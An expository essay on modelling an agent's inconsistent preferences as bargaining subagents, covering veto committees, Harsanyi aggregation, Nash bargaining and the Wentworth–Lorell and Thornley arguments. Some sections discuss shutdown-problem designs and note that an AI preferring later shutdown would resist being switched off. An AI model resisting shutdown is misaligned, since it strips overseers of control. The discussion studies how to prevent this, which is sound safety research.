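# Internal bargaining among subagents as a model of how an AI's preferences become unified

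## How an inconsistent agent can be described as several subagents

An agent, whether a person, a company or an AI system, can have preferences that conflict, and it can lack a preference between some of its options. If an AI has such preferences, the AI itself or its training could later make them consistent. Internal bargaining is one model of how this could happen and which goals would result. It describes the agent as a coalition of subagents, each with consistent preferences, and treats consolidation, the process by which the agent comes to act on one unified set of goals, as a deal among them. If the starting preferences alone determine the outcome of that deal, a developer who could measure them could predict what the AI will end up pursuing, but if the terms of the deal also affect the outcome, measuring the preferences is not enough.

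The idea predates the current interest in AI agents. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. Economists studying self-control developed similar models, in which a far-sighted self and a series of short-sighted selves share one body. Bade and Segal-Halevi (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, note that their mathematics of a family sharing one garden also fits a single person who views the same options through several frames. In all of this work, a subagent is a way of describing the agent and may or may not match a physical part.

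### Preferences, gaps and cycles

A utility function gives each option a number, so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers and is indifferent between options with equal numbers. Most real choices involve risk, so the options are often lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An expected utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of a single utility function. For example, it values an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0 at 5, so it chooses that lottery over a guaranteed outcome worth 4.

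*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) describes four conditions on preferences that together make an agent an expected utility maximiser. Completeness requires that of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both of two options does not change which is better. Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B. The resulting utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

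An agent can fall short of this by having gaps or cycles in its preferences. An agent has a preference gap between two options when it prefers neither but is not indifferent between them, since a small improvement to one does not settle the choice. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete. A cycle is a loop of strict preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent with a cycle that will pay a little for each swap to an option it prefers can end up with its original option and less money.

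### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses pizza toppings to illustrate gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has. If someone adds a small coupon to the pepperoni pizza, an agent holding the mushroom pizza still declines to swap, whereas an indifferent agent would swap for the coupon.

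No utility function over toppings produces this behaviour, but a committee of two does. One member values only pepperoni and the other only mushroom, and the committee accepts a change only if it leaves neither worse off. Plain cheese gives the members utilities (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). If the combined pizza is unavailable, the committee's final topping depends on where it starts. A committee that starts with pepperoni keeps it, because the pepperoni member vetoes a swap to mushroom, and a committee that starts with mushroom keeps mushroom for the corresponding reason. Nobody can exploit this committee through a series of trades, since it refuses any trade that makes either member worse off.

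One could instead assign the agent a full ranking and treat the gap as an undiscovered preference. Wentworth describes this option and calls the result a "weak" utility function. It agrees with every preference the agent has, and the modeller chooses whether it ranks pepperoni above mushroom or the reverse. The objection is that the agent has a real disposition to stay put, not a hidden ranking to discover.

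As in the pizza case, a veto committee can exactly reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members. This is a strong result about how preferences can be described, but weaker evidence about what is inside the agent, partly because the committee need not be unique. Suppose the pepperoni member came to like mushroom slightly better than plain cheese, and the mushroom member came to like pepperoni slightly better than plain cheese. The committee would still accept and refuse exactly the same trades. The members' utilities also only rank the options, so replacing the pepperoni member's 1 with 100 changes nothing, but bargaining theory needs more than rankings. In 2023 Wentworth argued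 that such a committee would tend to merge into a single maximiser.

A veto committee cannot rank two options when its members disagree about them. Bade and Segal-Halevi give the example of a couple who must share one bundle of goods. The first bundle gives the husband a utility of 1 and the wife 2; the second gives the husband 4 and the wife 1. Each spouse prefers a different bundle, so the couple cannot rank the two by unanimity. Adding up the utilities favours the second bundle, 5 to 3. Counting the wife's utility four times favours the first, 9 to 8. Adding the square root of the husband's utility to the wife's gives a tie at 3. All three methods respect unanimity wherever it exists. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove more generally that a family unanimously prefers one bundle to another exactly when every complete ranking that respects unanimity does too. Where the members disagree, some of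 these rankings favour one bundle and some favour the other. Consolidation has to rank these pairs as well, and the members' unanimous preferences don't determine how.

### Why vetoes never produce cycles and majorities can

A veto committee with consistent members can have any number of gaps in its preferences, but it cannot have a cycle. Each step around a cycle would leave no member worse off and at least one better off. A member that gained at some step would therefore have higher utility at the end of the cycle than at the start. This is impossible because the cycle starts and ends at the same option, which has only one utility for each member.

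Majority voting offers no such protection, even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one committee member ranks pepperoni above mushroom above onion, another ranks mushroom above onion above pepperoni, and a third ranks onion above pepperoni above mushroom. Then pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats onion, and onion beats pepperoni, each by two votes to one. If the committee pays ten cents for each change that a majority wants, then after three trades it has the pizza it started with and thirty cents less.

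McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, majority cycles generally extend to virtually the whole space of options, so a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. May (1954) addressed cycles within a single person in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, which used experimental evidence to argue that utility theory fails to fit many individuals' actual preferences, and treated those failures as a problem of aggregation inside the individual.

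The kind of inconsistency an agent displays limits which committee can describe it. A veto committee can describe gaps in the agent's preferences but not a genuine cycle, which requires a majority rule or some other arrangement that can override a member. Some apparent contradictions are neither gaps nor cycles. Wentworth's essay has a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The reversal disappears once "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as separate states. Similarly, a financial market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which an observer cannot see from prices alone. The traders will never vote to redistribute their own wealth, so the market has a gap between any two distributions of it. This is why economists cannot in general treat a market as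 one agent with one utility function.

### What a consistent whole must look like

If an agent made of consistent parts does become consistent itself, a theorem about societies says a good deal about the goal it will have. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved it for citizens and a social planner, but nothing in the mathematics depends on their being people. It has three assumptions:

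- every part is an expected utility maximiser;
- the whole is an expected utility maximiser;
- the whole respects unanimity, so that a lottery at least as good as another for every part is at least as good for the whole, and better for the whole if it is also better for some part.

Then the utility of the whole is a weighted sum of the utilities of the parts, U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with positive weights. (Harsanyi's own version asked only that the whole be indifferent whenever all the parts are, which gives a weighted sum but does not guarantee that the weights are positive.)

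An example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk shows the reason. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each one's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The utility for the whole is 1 if each gets a banana and 0 if each gets a coconut. If Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, the utility for the whole is an unknown number, x.

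In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like (an apple for Ann, a strawberry for Bob) or both get coconuts. In a second lottery, the coin flip decides which of them gets the liked fruit while the other gets a coconut. Both lotteries give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them. By unanimity, the whole is also indifferent, so x equals the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".

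Let w be the value to the whole of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so he has no stake in the choice, and the whole must value "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" at aw. By the same reasoning, the whole must value "coconut for Ann, apple for Bob" at sv, where v is the value of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. Therefore x = aw + sv.

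How much the whole cares about Ann relative to Bob depends on the weights w and v, which the theorem's assumptions leave open. It may care about Ann nine times as much as about Bob, or the reverse, and still satisfy every condition. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) says the weights "may be arbitrarily chosen", then derives unique weights from its own axioms. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reproves the weighted sum as an interim result and needs a further condition to reach equal weights. The same limit appears in work on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to have an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI acting for all of humanity and concludes only that the AI maximises a weighted sum "for some set of scalars".

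Giving subagents equal weights has no meaning until their utilities have a common unit. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example in which two groups of the same size choose between options a and b, and b is worth 0 to everyone. In one group, nine people in ten value a at 1 and the rest at −1. In the other, three in ten value a at 1 and the rest at −1. With equal weights, option a scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and wins. If all the utilities in the second group are tripled, option a scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and loses. Each person would make the same choices on either scale, so data on choices cannot show which scale is right. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that utilities in different units cannot be added, but replies that people compare each other's gains all the time, and that these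 judgements have a meaning even though they are open to error. That reply is plausible for Harsanyi's example of concert tickets among friends. It is less clear what the corresponding judgement would be for two subagents, and being part of the same agent does not by itself give them a common unit.

The theorem's conclusion still holds approximately when its unanimity assumption is slightly violated. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if a group utility function violates unanimity by no more than some small amount, it stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. The theorem also assumes that the whole is an expected utility maximiser, which requires complete preferences. A veto committee's preferences are incomplete, so it has no single weighted sum even though it respects unanimity perfectly. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s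 Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, work out what happens without completeness. They represent an incomplete preference over lotteries by a set of utility functions, with one lottery ranked above another only when all of them agree, and a set of weighted sums replaces the single one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a condition under which society's set must contain a weighted sum for every combination of utility functions formed by taking one from each individual's set. The theorem therefore describes what a consolidated agent looks like but gives no reason for an agent with incomplete preferences to consolidate.

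### Bargaining as a way to choose

Bargaining theory studies how parties settle on one outcome when several would benefit them all, so it may explain how the weights are set. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach together, and a disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no party can gain without another losing. A bargaining rule picks one outcome based on the feasible set and the disagreement point.

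Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, idealised the parties heavily. They are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's preferences. They can agree on lotteries as well as on definite outcomes, which makes the feasible set convex: the straight line between any two feasible points is feasible too. Nash then asked what a reasonable rule should satisfy, and four conditions turned out to be enough. In the modern terms that de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, uses, they are:

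- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same.
- Scale covariance: measuring one party's utility from a different zero or in a different unit does not change which agreement the parties reach.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would agree on some outcome, and other outcomes then become unavailable, they still agree on it.

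Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a rival rule from different axioms. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that maximising the sum of utilities does not usually count as a bargaining rule, since it can leave a party with less than it would get by walking away.

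Symmetry is a condition on utilities, not on the goods behind them, so an even split of utility gains can be a very uneven split of whatever the parties are dividing. De Clippel constructs several problems that are identical when expressed in utilities. In one, two people who care only about expected money can share up to four dollars, and the natural deal gives each of them two. In another, the first person's utility is a quarter of the dollars received, and the Nash solution gives that person eight dollars on average and the other person two.

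In a simple symmetric case, two subagents divide one unit of a resource, such as an AI's computing time. If subagent 1 gets the share x and subagent 2 gets the rest, their utilities are 10√x and 10√(1−x), so each additional portion adds less utility than the one before. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything, which makes the disagreement point (0, 0). The frontier is a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10), because the squares of the two utilities add to 100. The product of the gains is 100√(x(1−x)), which is largest at x = ½, so the Nash solution is an equal split, with utilities of about (7.07, 7.07).

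An agent that maximised u₁ + u₂, with weights of 1:1, would choose that same split. Every point on the frontier is the best choice for some pair of weights. Outcomes with the same weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ lie on a straight line, and the agent chooses a point on the line furthest out that still touches the feasible set. Where the frontier is smooth, only one line touches it at a given point, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights. On the quarter circle, the ratio of the weights at any point equals the ratio of the two utilities there.

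| Share of subagent 1 | Utilities | Product of gains | Weights that choose this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (7.07, 7.07) | 50 | 1:1 |
| 0.64 | (8, 6) | 48 | 4:3 |
| 0.80 | (8.94, 4.47) | 40 | 2:1 |
| 0.90 | (9.49, 3.16) | 30 | 3:1 |

An observer who saw the subagents settle on a share of 0.8 could therefore infer that, at least in this choice, the whole agent acted as if subagent 1 had double weight.

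The ratio of the weights depends on the units. Writing subagent 1's utility as 20√x instead describes the same preferences, and the Nash solution is still an equal split, as scale covariance requires. But a 1:1 sum in the new units would give subagent 1 four fifths of the resource, and the weights that reproduce the equal split are now 1:2. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, but a bargaining rule like Nash's does, because it picks an outcome without any common unit and the weights follow from that outcome.

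Nash's proof uses the same geometry. The utilities can be scaled so that the solution is (1, 1). Then no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2, since a mixture of such a point with (1, 1) would have a larger product. So the feasible set fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution for that square, and by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the solution for the smaller feasible set. In these units the solution also maximises the sum of the utilities. In the original units, it maximises a weighted sum in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain.

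The frontier must be smooth at the chosen trade to give a single pair of weights, and in Nash's own example it isn't. Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife. The best trade by Nash's rule raises Bill's utility by 12 units and Jack's by 5. It sits at a corner, where many different lines touch the frontier. Weighting each person's utility by one divided by his gain gives a Bill-to-Jack ratio of 5:12, but any weight on Bill's utility between a third and a half of the weight on Jack's would select the same trade.

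## The view that subagents will contract into one utility maximiser

The subagents in the veto committee of *Why Subagents?* never bargain, because the committee considers each offer separately, so a bargaining rule cannot choose an outcome for them. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that capable subagents would not keep vetoing offers this way, because they would miss gains that they could share. Wentworth came to agree, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract the earlier essay's claim that an agent can have preference gaps without being worse off. They argue that such an agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does better by the agent's own original preferences. The subagents can reach a better strategy by signing a contract, a binding agreement about how the whole agent will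 choose in future, and they have a reason to keep signing contracts until the agent maximises one utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the argument down in response to a safety proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He had suggested deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. If agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, an AI built this way might not keep the incomplete preferences its designers gave it.

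### What a market of vetoes gives up

Soares first put the case to Wentworth in terms of markets. Suppose Alice and Bob form a market in which each has a veto. An outsider offers a trade in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and Alice refuses. The outsider then offers a trade in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both trades, and Alice had then given Bob one pepper, each would have ended up with one more pepper.

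Wentworth first argued that groups of rational traders provably don't act like a single agent. Soares replied that the proof covers only traders who make no side deals, and that people who badly want peppers and are clever enough to see the gain they are missing will look for a way to make such a deal.

The subagents can reach such a contract without side payments. Suppose the market is about to receive one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1; in the other, their positions are reversed. Each can veto an offer that would make them worse off, so the market refuses whichever one comes. If Alice and Bob agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50. Once the offer arrives, the one who stands to lose $1 would rather refuse it, so the agreement benefits both only if they make it before they know which offer is coming and keep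 it afterwards.

Soares conceded that many existing systems fail to capture such gains. For example, the pancreas and the thalamus do not arrange side payments in the body's chemical fuel. The prediction is about agents that are good at getting what they want.

Soares also accepted that Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone do not determine which agreement they should reach, because the two utilities have no common unit. They also need something like a shared idea of what is fair. He hoped that some answers would stand out as natural, such as giving each party a utility halfway between its best and its worst deal, which gives the same result in any units. So even in the first version of the argument, the group would come to have one goal, but its members' preferences were not enough to determine which one.

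### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the example. John and David have to share one pizza, and their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David are occasionally offered a different pizza in exchange for the one they have, and either can veto the swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

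Treating each refusal as a tie does not give the pair a utility function. Anchovy would tie with both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have to tie with each other, but John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

In the simplest contract, John agrees to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four toppings they do not have. (These probabilities are an illustration; the offers in the essay are random, with no probabilities specified.) Without the contract, they end up with mushroom 4 times in 64, anchovy 9 times, pepperoni 14 times and sausage 37 times. With it, those counts are 1, 7, 19 and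 37. John's expected utility rises from 3.23 to 3.34, and David's from 3.23 to 3.25.

David gains very little, and with other offers he would lose. In a second illustration, also with invented probabilities, the pair have a 1/4 chance of starting with mushroom and a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy. They then get a single offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes they keep what they started with, so John's expected utility is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1 = 1.25 and David's is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. If both give up their vetoes, John's expected utility doubles to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25. David would lose anchovy three times as often as he would gain it, so he will not agree to give up his veto.

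Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability q, decided by a random draw when they sign. John then expects 1 + 1.5q and David expects 3 − 0.75q. John does better than with vetoes if q is above 1/6, and David does better if q is below 2/3, so any value in between benefits both.

They choose q to keep the probability of anchovy the same as before. That probability was 3/4, and under the contract it is 1/4 + 3/4(1 − q), so q has to be 1/3. The contract's only net effect is then to replace a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it uses only the two rankings. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, however strong their preferences are and whatever units they use to measure them.

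### From one contract to a utility function

The same method works whenever an agent's preferences are what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete. This means the agent prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Wentworth's earlier pizza coupon case also fits this definition.

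The contract adds a preference for C over A with probability p and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes the agent end up with C more often, and raising q makes it end up with C less often. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C more frequent than it was under the vetoes, p can be lowered while q stays at 1. At p = 0, C would be less frequent than it was originally, so some value of p between 0 and 1 restores its original frequency. If setting both to 1 makes C less frequent, as in the second pizza example, q can be lowered instead while p stays at 1. Either way, C ends up as frequent as before, and some of the probability of A moves to B, which every subagent prefers to A. The method works only if both kinds of offer have some chance of arriving. For example, if nobody will ever offer anchovy for mushroom, John has nothing to give David in return.

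Wentworth and Lorell then show that an agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already has a utility function, at least over a finite set of options. They start with each option in its own set and merge two sets whenever the agent has no preference between any option in one and any option in the other, until no more sets can merge. For any two sets that remain, the agent must prefer some option X in one to some option Y in the other, or the two would have merged. If Z is any other option in Y's set, the agent has no preference between Y and Z. Having no preference between X and Z either would make its preferences strongly incomplete, so it must prefer one to the other. It cannot prefer Z to X, because it would then also prefer Z to Y. So it prefers X to Z. Repeating this step shows that it prefers everything in X's set to everything in Y's set. The sets therefore form a single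 ranking, and numbering them from worst to best gives a utility for every option.

Together, the two results show that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can always sign a contract that improves on them. The only preferences that no contract can improve on are those with a utility function. If the subagents can sign any contract they like, and the set of possible contracts includes its own limits (so that there is always a best contract to find, rather than an endless series of better ones), they will reach such preferences unless their negotiations break down.

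Expected utility maximisation requires more than a ranking of options, because the agent must also weigh risks consistently. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) fills most of this gap with a result about AI systems that serve several people. It considers two parties choosing a policy for a shared agent, where a policy specifies what the agent will do after everything it might observe. Because the agent can choose randomly between policies at the start, every policy on the Pareto frontier maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, for some fixed weights. If the parties share the same beliefs, this amounts to maximising the expected value of one utility function, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. So subagents who share the same beliefs and bargain until no joint gains are left will together act as an expected utility maximiser, even if none of them intended to.

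### Which utility function the contract produces

The argument shows that John and David should sign some contract but leaves the terms open. In the second pizza example, John always gives up his veto, and these are some of the values of q they could agree on:

| Probability that David gives up his veto | John expects | David expects | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.25 | 2.88 | 0 |
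| 1/3 (anchovy unchanged) | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.063 |
| 5/12 (Nash solution) | 1.63 | 2.69 | 0.070 |
| 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 0.063 |
| 2/3 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0 |

John wants the highest possible q and David wants the lowest. The recipe of keeping anchovy unchanged gives q = 1/3, while the Nash solution, with the vetoes as the disagreement point, gives 5/12. Wentworth and Lorell use their recipe only to prove that an improvement exists, and they acknowledge that their argument does not show which preferences the agent will end up with when it has many gaps at once. They call what remains "a bargaining problem".

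The random draw adds a second source of variation. Suppose John and David sign at q = 5/12. With probability 5/12, they become an agent that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. An agent that gave John and David equal weight would rank them the same way, with totals of 5, 4 and 3. With probability 7/12, David keeps his veto, and they become an agent that prefers both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom but will not swap one for the other. If we count this as a tie, as Wentworth and Lorell do, the agent acts as if David had exactly twice John's weight, since pepperoni and anchovy then both score 7 and mushroom scores 4. Two pairs of subagents with identical preferences and an identical contract could therefore end up with different utility functions because of the random draw.

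Weights of 1:2 also explain why the terms are so open here. Every contract in the table gives the same total when David's utility counts double. At q = 1/3, for example, the total is 1.5 + 2 × 2.75 = 7. This stretch of the Pareto frontier is a straight line, so the same weights fit every deal on it and don't determine which one John and David should choose. Where the frontier curves, as it did when two subagents divided one unit of a resource, choosing a deal also determines the weights the whole agent acts on.

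Economists have found the same dependence in markets. Wentworth and Lorell's alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". In a complete market, people can sign a contract for every contingency. The economist John Cochrane's *aggregation notes* describe how the members of such a market can act as if they shared one objective, with weights on the members that stay fixed over time. But the objective depends on the weights. For example, the market as a whole is more averse to risk when its more risk-averse members have more weight. The weights in turn depend on the initial distribution of wealth, which the members' tastes don't determine.

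Wentworth and Lorell argue that a market that does not behave like one agent has unclaimed gains, so a third party could design the missing contracts and charge for them. They ask why economists who deny that real markets have a single utility function have not got rich this way. One fair answer is that the contracts are expensive to design and explain, which Wentworth and Lorell themselves say would be most of the work.

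Wentworth's later *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) uses subagents in a design for an AI that accepts being switched off. The AI has two subagents, one that plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button and one that plans as if somebody will. Each can veto anything the AI does. According to the proposal, the vetoes still leave "a lot of degrees of freedom" in how far the AI pursues each subagent's goals, so the designer must also allocate bargaining power, giving most of it to the subagent that plans for no shutdown. In the discussion of the proposal, Wentworth expects the two to merge into an expected utility maximiser "of some sort", and adds that the probability it appears to assign to a press of the button would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power. A critic doubted that a designer could allocate this power, since any subagent with a veto can threaten to block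 everything unless it gets an equal share.

### What the argument assumes

The pizza contract requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. Suppose John thinks the probability that they will start with mushroom is 1/2, and David thinks it is 1/6. John then needs q to be above 1/2 and David needs it below 2/5, so no value suits both. Wentworth and Lorell mention this difficulty and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it, since people who disagree about the facts can each expect to win a bet.

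Critch and Russell work out what such a deal looks like. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to an even split, which gives each of them 20. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities cannot follow this policy. With equal weights it always splits the cake, and with weights unequal enough to give someone the whole cake, it gives it to the same person whatever the colour.

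The policy that Alice and Bob both prefer needs weights that change with the evidence. Critch and Russell show that the robot should multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot observes. If the weights start out equal, a red cake changes them to 9:1 in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it. So subagents with different beliefs can still agree on a single policy, but the agent's priorities will shift towards whichever subagent predicted events better. Someone who inferred the agent's weights from its choices one year might find them wrong the next, even though no subagent had changed its preferences or broken the deal.

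An option can also be valuable for what it leads to, which complicates the argument. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones, John and David should want mushroom even though neither likes it much. Mushroom becomes less valuable to them as their time to trade runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. Wentworth and Lorell think the argument would survive if each subagent counted what it expects to get from an option later as well as how much it likes the option itself. But these values change over time, so the contract would probably have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They present this as work still to do, and describe the whole essay as an intuitive version of an argument that they hope others will make rigorous.

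One objection to the essay is that a randomised contract can still miss an improvement that every subagent wants. Suppose that offers of pepperoni for anchovy arrive three times as often as offers of anchovy for mushroom. To keep its chance of holding anchovy constant, the agent accepts every swap from mushroom to anchovy but has only a 1/3 chance of being willing to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If it starts with mushroom and receives one offer of each kind in turn, there is a 2/3 chance that it stops at anchovy, although every subagent prefers pepperoni to mushroom. In those cases, the preference gap between anchovy and pepperoni also remains. This is harmless while the two can count as tied, but if someone adds a small coupon to the pepperoni pizza and David still refuses to swap, the agent's preferences are strongly incomplete again.

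This shows that a better contract is possible, but the argument requires only a contract that beats the vetoes, and if gains remain, the subagents have a reason to sign another. The objection does raise a doubt about what the best contract looks like, though. David could agree to swap anchovy for pepperoni only when the anchovy pizza had replaced a mushroom one. That would capture the missed improvement without giving up any of the anchovy pizzas they started with. But the agent would then treat the same pizza differently depending on how it got it, and filling the gaps was supposed to remove this kind of dependence on history.

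The subagents may also dislike the process of completing their preferences. If they find negotiating burdensome or don't want to leave their future to a random draw, they could prefer to keep the gaps. Even a slight aversion could be enough, since in the example with three offers the simple contract raised David's expected utility by only 1/64. Some gaps also protect things that an agent values. A parent may have no preference between a world with their own child and a world in which they had a different child instead. Few parents would take a pill that turned this gap into indifference, because they would then be willing to exchange their child for a trivial sum. The argument is only about which outcomes become more likely, so it doesn't address these objections unless the outcomes themselves include how the agent came to choose them.

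The assumption that matters most for AI is that the subagents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. In the pizza example, John and David judge each offer only by whether they like the new pizza better than the old one, yet the contract is worth signing only because of trades they expect later. If they also looked ahead while trading, they might not need the contract. Thornley replies to the essay that a far-sighted agent can avoid the loss by following a different rule for choosing, and keep its preference gaps. Wentworth and Lorell recognise the mismatch and answer that it is realistic when something other than the agent does the planning. A designer, evolution or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) could set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. For a trained AI, the pressure to fill the gaps would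 then come from the training process, and its strength would depend on how often the training tasks penalise the agent for having them.

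## The view that preference gaps can persist without loss

In the pizza example, John and David consider each swap separately and refuse any that either of them dislikes. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen argue that this way of choosing causes their loss, and that an agent with the same preference gaps can avoid it by choosing differently. If they are right, a competent agent never has to settle on one utility function. This matters to Thornley because his shutdown proposal relies on lasting gaps. An AI that came to prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one would have a reason to resist being shut down.

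### A loss that comes from the choice rule

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as an attempt to show that breaking some supposed requirement of rationality can cost agents money and leave them with nothing they didn't already have, even if they foresee every offer.

The veto rule fails in a version with three options. Let A be a pepperoni pizza with a small coupon, A-minus the same pizza without the coupon, and B a mushroom pizza. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preference gap between B and each of them. It holds A-minus and knows that someone will offer B for A-minus and, if it accepts, will then offer A for B. Under the veto rule, the subagent that prefers pepperoni blocks the first swap, so the second offer never comes. The agent keeps A-minus, although two swaps would have given it A. This is the single-sweetening money pump, although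 here the agent only misses a gain and loses no money.

If the offers come in the opposite order, the veto rule works well. An agent that starts with A, and can swap it for B and then B for A-minus, vetoes the first swap and keeps A. An agent that swaps freely whenever it has no preference could go from A to B to A-minus. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) discusses this "souring" order and proposes a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent may swap A for B, but it must then keep B.

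Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gave up A for a choice between C and D, which it would do only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If C is worse than A, the agent takes D under the policy, which goes against its preferences only if D is worse than C. But then D would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A.

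The policy covers only options the agent has already turned down, so it does not fully solve the sweetening order. When the agent decides whether to keep A-minus, it has not yet turned anything down. If it expected to choose B over A at the second step, it could keep A-minus without breaking the policy. To be sure of avoiding the loss, it has to treat A as something it would be passing up now, which means comparing whole plans. It can keep A-minus, swap once for B, or swap twice for A. Keeping A-minus is worse than swapping twice, so the agent rules it out and can follow either of the other plans.

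| How the agent chooses | Possible results from A-minus, with offers of B and then A | Possible results from A, with offers of B and then A-minus |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes every swap across a gap | A-minus | A |
| Swaps or stays at will across a gap | A-minus, B or A | A, B or A-minus |
| Also refuses anything worse than an option it turned down earlier | A-minus, B or A | A or B |
| Also compares whole plans in advance | B or A | A or B |

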